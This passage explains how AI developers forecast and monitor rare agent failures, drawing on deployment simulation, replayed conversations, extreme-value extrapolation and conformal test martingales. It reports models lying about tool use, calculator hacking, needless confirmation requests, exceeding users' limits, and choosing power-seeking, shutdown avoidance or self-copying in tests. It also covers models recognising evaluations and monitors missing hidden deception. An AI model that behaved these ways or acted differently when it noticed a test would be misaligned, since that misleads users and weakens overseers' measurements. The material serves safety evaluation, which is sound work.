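The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. If the company forecast 80 unauthorized actions per million episodes, a typical error would put the real rate at about 53 or 120, and 120 is over its limit of 100. The forecast would need to be below about 67 for the real rate to stay under the limit despite a typical error.

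Williams and colleagues had also preregistered two statistical tests, publicly filing the hypotheses and the method of analysis in advance. The tests score a forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures that occurred. To compare the simulation with the difficult prompts, they averaged the difference in scores over nine categories. They then calculated how often chance would produce an average at least this favorable to the simulation if each category's difference were equally likely to favor either method. The nine differences can favor the two methods in 512 combinations, and 24 of these give an average at least as favorable to the simulation, so p = 24/512 = 0.0469. The test has only nine data points, although the outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations.

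The history of the forecasts complicates this result. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. They then found and corrected one mistake in each of the two baselines, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

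| Version of the forecasts | p against difficult prompts | p against the previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.135 | 0.642 |
| April 20, outcomes not yet seen | 0.0059 | 0.199 |
| Baselines corrected after the outcomes were known | 0.0469 | 0.6567 |

Williams and colleagues warn against calling the 0.0469 confirmatory. The choice is between a blinded result with a faulty baseline and a corrected result that is not blinded. Both favor the simulation, which is encouraging, but a second preregistered release would be better evidence than either.

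The simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change, scoring better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Its forecast was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-5.4's similarity to GPT-5.2 in many categories and partly to a bias in the simulation, which matters most when there is little change to detect. Before release, a developer does not know which categories will change, so it cannot use the simulation for those and the old rate for the rest.

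The table shows some of the rates behind these results, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

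The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and a developer that relied on the old rate would have missed a threefold increase. The simulation still had a worse average score than the old rates, but only because of fabricated facts. That one category could change the result because the scoring rule gives common misbehaviors much more influence than rare ones.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

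OpenAI calls it calculator hacking when a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated deployment would have found it before release. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it involves only one behavior, which was fairly common and which they already knew about.

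For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It also predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled. On the scale of the company's claim, this would be a forecast of 17 failures per million, comfortably within the limit, and an actual rate of 352.

To find out where such errors came from, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The openings came from the right deployment, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. To isolate the effect of the openings, the team kept GPT-5.4 and the simulation fixed and switched from GPT-5.2's openings to GPT-5.4's. The replay with GPT-5.4's openings checks the second factor in the formula above, and the switch checks the first.

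The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was generating the replies through different software from the product's, a problem they have since fixed. If so, that is encouraging for the method, because a developer can repair its own software but cannot control what customers will ask. But the evidence comes from a single release, in which the old and new models were similar. A new version that could place orders, for example, would change the conversation openings much more.

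A developer can't run this comparison on a model it has not released, but it can rerun the old model on that model's own past conversations and measure how far the simulated rates differ from the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.4. The differences led OpenAI to call the method "still experimental" and to warn of sometimes significant biases. Correcting the new model's forecast by the factor measured on the old model would assume that the environment distorts both models' behavior alike.

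The age of the openings matters too. Williams and colleagues sampled openings from each model's whole period of use, to cover more situations and smooth out seasonal changes. They later found that misbehavior rates in a typical category varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models, although changes to the product's standing instructions may explain some of this. They now think openings from the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

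### Whether the replays look like tests

Williams and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.2 would think replayed conversations were tests. They asked separate copies of the model to classify complete conversations as real use or evaluation. They had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about oversight. They then compared the results for real use, replays and conventional tests.

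| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The copies that classified the conversations relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations they mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

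This is a large improvement over conventional tests and removes most of the cues that worried the engineer, but not enough of them to guarantee the company's claim. Even if the verdict "this is an evaluation" were the only cue available to an agent, the difference between 5.38% and 5.12% would, by Santos-Grueiro's formula, allow its behavior to differ between the two settings by about 0.6 percentage points. That is far more than the 0.01% maximum failure rate the company has promised. The measurements also concern GPT-5.2, and a more capable model might notice more cues.

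An agent that uses tools is much harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, servers and earlier actions, and the developer can rarely reconstruct all of these. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools. It gives that model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

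Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They showed a model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it which was real. When the tool simulator had none of the extra information, the model chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of it, the model did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

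The results most relevant to the company's agent come from similar replays, in which GPT-5.5 showed slightly more misbehavior than GPT-5.4, nearly all of it low in severity. GPT-5.5 sometimes ignored the user's limits on what it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI later reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that, in coding tasks, the newer model was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the absolute rates remained low.

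But a simulation that usually looks real may still leave out the state that a rare failure depends on. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports this limitation in its tests of customer-service agents with simulated tools. The simulation ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught faulty tool calls and a misconfigured server, but it did not test delays, side effects or anything that persists between conversations. The agent's expiring login belongs to that last group.

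### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside researchers do not have a developer's private conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who got free access and agreed to the release of their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations with replies from five recent OpenAI models. They then compared the rates of misbehavior in the new replies with those in OpenAI's real traffic.

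For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% of the forecasts for all five models were within a factor of about 11. That is surprisingly good for forecasts based on chats two or three years old. The replays produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the original chats could not have contained it. In the main study, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic, and the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time.

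Forecast errors were about 37 times larger than elsewhere in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll regard as most closely tied to agentic use, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting whether a task is complete. This figure needs some caution because they also give an average error of 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, including these six, so the two figures can't be averages of the same kind. The gap is still plausible, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting. An outsider forecasting the company's agent from WildChat would face the problem of overlap, because customers will ask for things that hardly any chat in the collection contains.

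Outsiders also rarely see a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it, its average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but its error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll then used GPT-5.4 to judge replies from 15 models made by four developers, including OpenAI. The resulting ranking of the models agreed closely with one from an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios. They concede that an OpenAI model may favor other OpenAI models, and that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as factual errors. The close match is therefore weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

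### What a replay leaves out

A replay tests one reply, but the company's claim is about whole episodes. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might violate its harassment policy, but the share of conversations with a violation also depends on how long conversations are and whether violations cluster in a few of them. Simulating several replies in a row did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but that result is less reassuring for an agent whose later actions depend on its earlier ones. The estimate also leaves out the effect of OpenAI's other safeguards, so OpenAI expects customers to encounter a lower rate.

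The forecasts are based on a selected part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, outside software that calls the models directly, Codex, employees' conversations, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Most of the company's customers would fall into one of these groups, so we can learn little from the forecasts about businesses that connect an agent to their files. The company would have to run the method on its own records.

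The grader was also a language model, GPT-5, and it partly relied on reading the models' reasoning. If future models reason less openly, it will miss more deception, possibly both before and after release. A forecast could then match the measured rate exactly while both were too low. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* gives some evidence of how well a monitor detects unfamiliar misbehavior. The monitor caught nearly all of 21 serious incidents that people had labeled. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from its instructions, it rated fewer than half of such cases as serious, although it still rated 95% of them at the next level down or higher.

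Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. They assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds, and that their audit would notice any that occurred at least 10 times in the roughly 700,000 real conversations they sampled after release. To keep the total chance of a miss at 5%, they allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. A kind expected to occur 20 times has that chance, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%. They found nothing new, which supports the prediction. But if the audit notices only half the cases of an unfamiliar behavior, the lowest rate it can reliably detect is about twice as high.

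For kinds of misbehavior it already tracks, OpenAI puts the detection floor at about one in 200,000 messages. The company's limit of one in 10,000 episodes is well above both floors, so a large enough replay could in principle test it. A replay is more likely to miss rarer and more serious failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

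OpenAI evaluated its own method, using its own models, grader and private data. Preregistration makes it harder to choose the analysis after seeing the result, and the team reported its corrections and its worst error. Outsiders still can't repeat the comparison with real traffic. The WildChat study comes closest to making this possible, but its real rates also come from OpenAI.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the tests

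Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get below such floors by learning more from each test query. A query that the model answered safely once may still have a one in 1,000 chance of producing a failure each time it is run. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by running the query many times or, if the failure is a specific text, calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of the text. Repeated runs of one prompt are a poor substitute for new prompts when the company wants an average failure rate, but here they help show how the risk varies from query to query.

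The method then extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the test to the still riskier ones that a larger deployment will contain. Each elicitation probability *p* becomes a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives three possible shapes for the upper end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the shape known as Gumbel. For high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ then falls along a nearly straight line:

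log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one query in *n* exceeds is the one for which the left side equals log(1/*n*), so

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a,

and the corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (The paper prints the formula for Q(n) with the sign of *b* reversed.)

Suppose the company runs 1,000 test queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Between these points, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. On the fitted line, it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. One query in 10,000 should therefore have a probability above 0.56%, one in 100,000 above 2.1%, and one in a million above 5.4%. If the company had run each test query only once, it would have had at least a 90% chance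 of seeing no failures. In a million queries, the riskiest 1% alone should produce about five failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances from Anthropic's models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The probabilities were mostly so small, though, that the absolute errors stayed below 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and a developer that underestimates a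 risk may release a model it should have held back.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, using 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. When no test query had made the model favor the misaligned choice, the average forecast of how often a query would do so was off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method. But the queries were multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that the answers may not match what a model does in open-ended use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raised the same objection to questionnaires.

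The calculation assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and study only the effect of scale. The company would better meet it by drawing its test queries from customers' past requests, and Williams and colleagues mention such methods as a possible extension of deployment simulation. But past requests may stop matching deployment queries as attackers adjust to what works and customers find new uses for a better agent.

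Even when the distribution stays the same, the extrapolation also assumes that the ten riskiest test queries belong to the same trend as the riskiest deployment queries. If 1% of customers' episodes contain a hostile e-mail, about 30 of 3,000 randomly drawn requests will contain one, and the ten highest elicitation probabilities will probably come from those requests. If only one episode in 100,000 contains one, the test will probably include none, and the fitted line will describe the ordinary hazards of office work, regardless of how the agent would respond to a hostile e-mail. The method also uses just ten points, so an unusual test set can shift the forecast considerably. The largest deployment in the experiments was only about a thousand times the size of the test.

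Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the calculation after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic, fit the line to that data, and forecast how much longer the deployment can run at low risk.

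## Checking for departures from exchangeability

Once customers are using an agent, the company can check whether the deployment outcomes look exchangeable with the test outcomes. Suppose the company has a second agent, which only manages calendars, so an unauthorized action does less harm. The company released it after 2 failures in 5,000 test episodes, and it then failed 9 times in its first 5,000 deployment episodes.

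### Shuffling the record

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the permutation test, which measures how unusual the order of a record is among all the orders it could have had. Before looking at the data, the tester chooses a statistic that will be large if exchangeability fails in the way she suspects. Here the statistic is the number of failures in deployment. The p-value is the share of all reorderings of the 10,000 outcomes in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real record. If the outcomes are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so the p-value will be 5% or lower at most 5% of the time.

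A random reordering puts each of the 11 failures in the deployment half with a probability of one half, almost independently of the others. The chance that 9 or more land there is

(55 + 11 + 1) / 2^11 = 67/2048 ≈ 0.033.

This is a one-sided p-value. If the tester would also have reported a surprising fall in failures, she should use the two-sided value, which is 0.065.

A low p-value is evidence against exchangeability but doesn't identify the cause. Customers may bring harder requests than the testers did, reviewers may score real logs more strictly, or the agent may behave worse when it doesn't think it is being tested. The p-value of 3.3% also isn't the probability that the outcomes are exchangeable. Under the best-fitting alternative, deployment episodes fail 4.5 times as often as tests, and this split of the failures is only 11 times as probable as it is under exchangeability. An engineer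 who was 90% sure of exchangeability before seeing the results, and considered only this alternative, would still be 45% sure of exchangeability afterward.

A high p-value is weak evidence for exchangeability. If the agent had failed 5 times in deployment instead of 9, the p-value would have been 0.23, even though the failure rate would have been two and a half times the test rate. When failures are rare, the test has little power, meaning little chance of detecting a real difference. With two equal batches and fewer than five failures in total, the p-value can't fall below 5%, however the failures are split. If the true failure rates were 1 in 10,000 in tests and 3 in 10,000 after release, the company would get a p-value below 5% only about 1% of the time with 5,000 test episodes and 5,000 deployment episodes. For an 80% chance, it would need roughly 67,000 of each.

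More deployment data can't make up for a small test. The office agent passed all 3,000 tests, so any failures must occur in deployment. With *k* failures in a million deployment episodes, the p-value is about (1,000,000/1,003,000)^k, which falls to 5% only at about 1,000 failures, ten times the company's limit of 100. The company should therefore also check its claim directly by counting failures, because a 101st would disprove it whether or not the outcomes look exchangeable.

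### Betting against exchangeability

The company will want to check more than once. If it ran a separate test at the 5% level on new data every week, and nothing changed all year, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. A *conformal test martingale* avoids this problem. A martingale is like a gambler's capital in a fair game, in which she expects to have as much after the next round as she has now.

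Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, describes how to build one. The monitor first gives each episode a score for strangeness, here 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean episode. It then ranks the newest episode among all those so far, as in conformal prediction:

pₙ = (number of higher scores + θₙ × number of equal scores) / n.

The count of equal scores includes the new episode, and θₙ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the episodes are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the failure rate. Failures get the lowest p-values, so too many low values suggest that failures are becoming more common.

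An imaginary gambler then bets against the even spread, starting with a capital of 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, uses a simple bet with two numbers, *a* and *b*. The gambler's capital is multiplied by *b*/*a* if the p-value is at most *a*, and by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) otherwise. Under exchangeability the first case has probability *a*, so the expected multiplier is

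a × b/a + (1 − a) × (1 − b)/(1 − a) = 1.

If the data are exchangeable, the game is fair and the gambler can't expect to get rich. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her capital ever reaches *c* is then at most 1/*c*. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retrain or not retrain* that raising an alarm at a capital of 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. They tried this on a model trained to predict the quality of white wines. When they switched to red wines, the capital rose to about 10^70.

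The gambler has to bet on p-values because bets on the outcomes themselves could never increase the capital. Such a bet would have to be fair at every possible failure rate, including 0 and 1. To be fair at a rate of 0, it could not gain on a clean episode, and to be fair at a rate of 1, it could not gain on a failure. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that p-values avoid this problem because they carry less information than the full data.

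### A run with rare failures

Suppose that, before testing the calendar agent, the company expected a failure rate of 0.04%, based on an earlier version, and decided to bet that the rate would rise to 0.2% on release. It sets *b* to 0.2% and *a* to the share of failures it would then expect in the whole record so far. This share starts at 0.04% and slowly rises. The company has to choose these figures before seeing the outcomes, because otherwise the game would not be fair.

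Suppose the 5,000 tests contain the expected 2 failures, the betting starts at release, and the agent then fails once every 555 episodes. Suppose also that the random tie-breaking gives no clean episode a p-value below *a*, which happens about half the time.

| Failure since release | Episodes since release | Capital multiplied by | Capital afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 555 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 1,665 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
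| 5th | 2,775 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 7th | 3,885 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 9th | 4,995 | 1.7 | 4.7 |

Every failure raises the gambler's capital, and every clean episode lowers it by between 0.08% and 0.16%. The ninth failure raises it much less than the first, because the monitor ranks new episodes against a record that already includes the earlier deployment failures. The higher failure rate gradually becomes normal, an effect that Vovk and colleagues call "decay".

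To judge how well such a bet could do, Vovk divides the record's probability under the changed rates by its highest probability under any constant rate. For the calendar agent, this ratio is 11 after 5,000 deployment episodes. However long the agent kept failing at the same rate, the ratio would never exceed about 54, so an alarm set at 100 would probably never go off. In Vovk's simulation, where the rate jumped from 10% to 40% halfway through 10,000 observations, the ratio reached about 10^259.

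The ceiling is low because the 5,000 tests give so little evidence about the old rate. With 20,000 tests and 8 failures, the ceiling would have been over 8 million. A large test is therefore still useful after release, as a baseline for deployment.

### Changes after a long quiet period

A gambler who bets against exchangeability tends to lose money while the data are exchangeable. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk ran a betting martingale with a starting capital of 1 on 9,298 handwritten digits. In their original order, which was not random, the capital grew to about 5 × 10^18. When he shuffled the digits, it fell to 0.014. If a change had come after that, the gambler would have had to multiply her capital by about 70 to get back to where she started.

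One remedy, the CUSUM procedure, raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of *c* since any earlier moment. It gives a weaker guarantee, that false alarms come at most once every *c* episodes in the long run. If *c* is 100, the company could get 10,000 false alarms in a million episodes, so it would need a much higher threshold.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the stronger guarantee by dividing the initial capital among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The method also compares each new case with a fixed reference set, which prevents decay. In their experiments, when a change came after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged observations, the method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods.

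They also prove that some delay is unavoidable. If the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay low, the delay must grow with the logarithm of the length of the quiet period before the change, even for a monitor given the rates before and after it. Suppose an agent's failure rate jumps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A monitor given both rates and the date of the change would need about 3,300 episodes on average to reach a capital of 100, and about 3 customers would see a failure in that time. If the change came at an unknown date after 100,000 quiet episodes, the delay would be roughly 11,500 episodes, with 11 or 12 failures.

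Since failures are rare and someone has to recognize them, Liu and colleagues recommend watching a score computed from each input. The score can give an early warning when, for example, users start asking a language model different questions. It is better suited to detecting common changes than rare failures. With 5,000 reference cases and the simplest error margin, the gambler can expect to gain only if the average rank of new scores shifts by at least about two percentage points. The calendar agent's rise from 2 failures to 9 would shift it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

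### Telling exchangeable from i.i.d.

Because i.i.d. outcomes are exchangeable, evidence against exchangeability is also evidence against the i.i.d. assumption. Vovk shows that whether data can be evidence against the i.i.d. assumption but not against exchangeability depends on whether the sequence has a fixed length.

If a sequence can continue without end, no test of that sequence can distinguish exchangeability from the i.i.d. assumption. If a pattern has a probability of at most 1% under every i.i.d. distribution, its probability under any exchangeable belief is also at most 1%, because by de Finetti's theorem it is an average of those i.i.d. probabilities. For example, suppose an engineer doesn't know which of two configurations she has, one that fails in about a tenth of episodes and one that fails in about a thousandth. Her record would look i.i.d. in either case, and she would need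 records from several installations to see that the rate varies.

In a sequence of fixed length, evidence against the i.i.d. assumption need not be evidence against exchangeability. Suppose seven reviewers each score one of seven episodes, in random order. The sequence of reviewers is exchangeable and always contains seven different names. If the company had instead picked one of the seven independently for each episode, with the same probabilities each time, the chance of seven different names would be at most 7!/7^7, or about 0.6%. The list of names is therefore strong evidence against the i.i.d. assumption but no evidence against exchangeability.

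For yes-or-no outcomes the gap is much smaller. The earlier example of exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses has the widest gap possible for that many tosses, and the gap grows only with the square root of the number of tosses. A company that monitors failures with no end date can ignore it.

Vovk adds that exchangeability is easy to produce by randomly permuting the data. Shuffling the company's logs would erase the evidence of a change, so the company has to keep them in their original order.

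### Changes that have not happened yet

All these checks use outcomes up to some date, so they can't distinguish the hypothesis that the calendar agent's failure rate will stay the same from the hypothesis that it will jump to 50% right after the last episode checked. The second hypothesis works like "grue", with the date of the check as the set time. If the company checks again a month later, it could rule out a jump during that month, but not a later one.

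The company's reasons for expecting no jump have to come from what it knows about causes. It may know that nobody has changed the model, that the permission system ignores the date and that no login is about to expire. The checks can also miss some changes that have already happened. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a sequence of coin tosses in which only the first coin has a different bias, a difference that no amount of later data can reliably reveal.

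### When to reopen the judgment

If the company knows that something relevant has changed, it shouldn't wait for an alarm before revisiting the steps whose assumptions the change affects.

| Event | What may no longer hold | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Test results describe the old version | Restate the system in the claim, then retest: the features that matter, test recognition, and replays of customers' requests |
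| New instructions or tools | Deployment has a feature that no test had | Check that the scoring rule covers the new actions, then check overlap and vary the new feature |
| Shift in users | The mix of cases has changed | Choose the classes again, reweight, and draw a new sample of requests |
| Incident | The tests may have missed a kind of case, or the estimated rate may be too low | Check the scoring, then find out whether the tests contained similar cases |

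The company should also start a new monitoring record when it releases a new version, because outcomes from the old and new versions may not be exchangeable. The forecast errors it found after earlier releases can still help it judge how far to trust the next forecast.

A shift in users doesn't always require new tests. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, an ordinary exchangeability test may raise an alarm even though the model handles young patients well. A shift to patients much older than those the model was trained on, or to a new microbe that is especially severe in children, would be harmful.

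Their method runs two martingales. One tracks only the inputs, and the other tracks the outcomes after reweighting for mild changes in the inputs. If only the first grows, the company can reweight its classes of cases. If both grow, customers may be bringing kinds of cases that the tests did not cover, so the company should check overlap. If only the second grows, the outcomes have changed for the same kinds of request, and the company should look for an unnoticed change in the system or a feature missing from its list.

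A single early failure in deployment is weak evidence against the company's claim, because an office agent that failed at exactly the rate the claim allows would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in the first 1,000 episodes. The kind of failure matters more than its effect on the count. If the tests included similar cases, the company can add the incident to its estimate for that class. If they did not, it needs to test such cases before it can say how often the agent will fail on them. If the agent handled nearly the same request correctly in a test, the engineer should check whether it had recognized that it was being tested.
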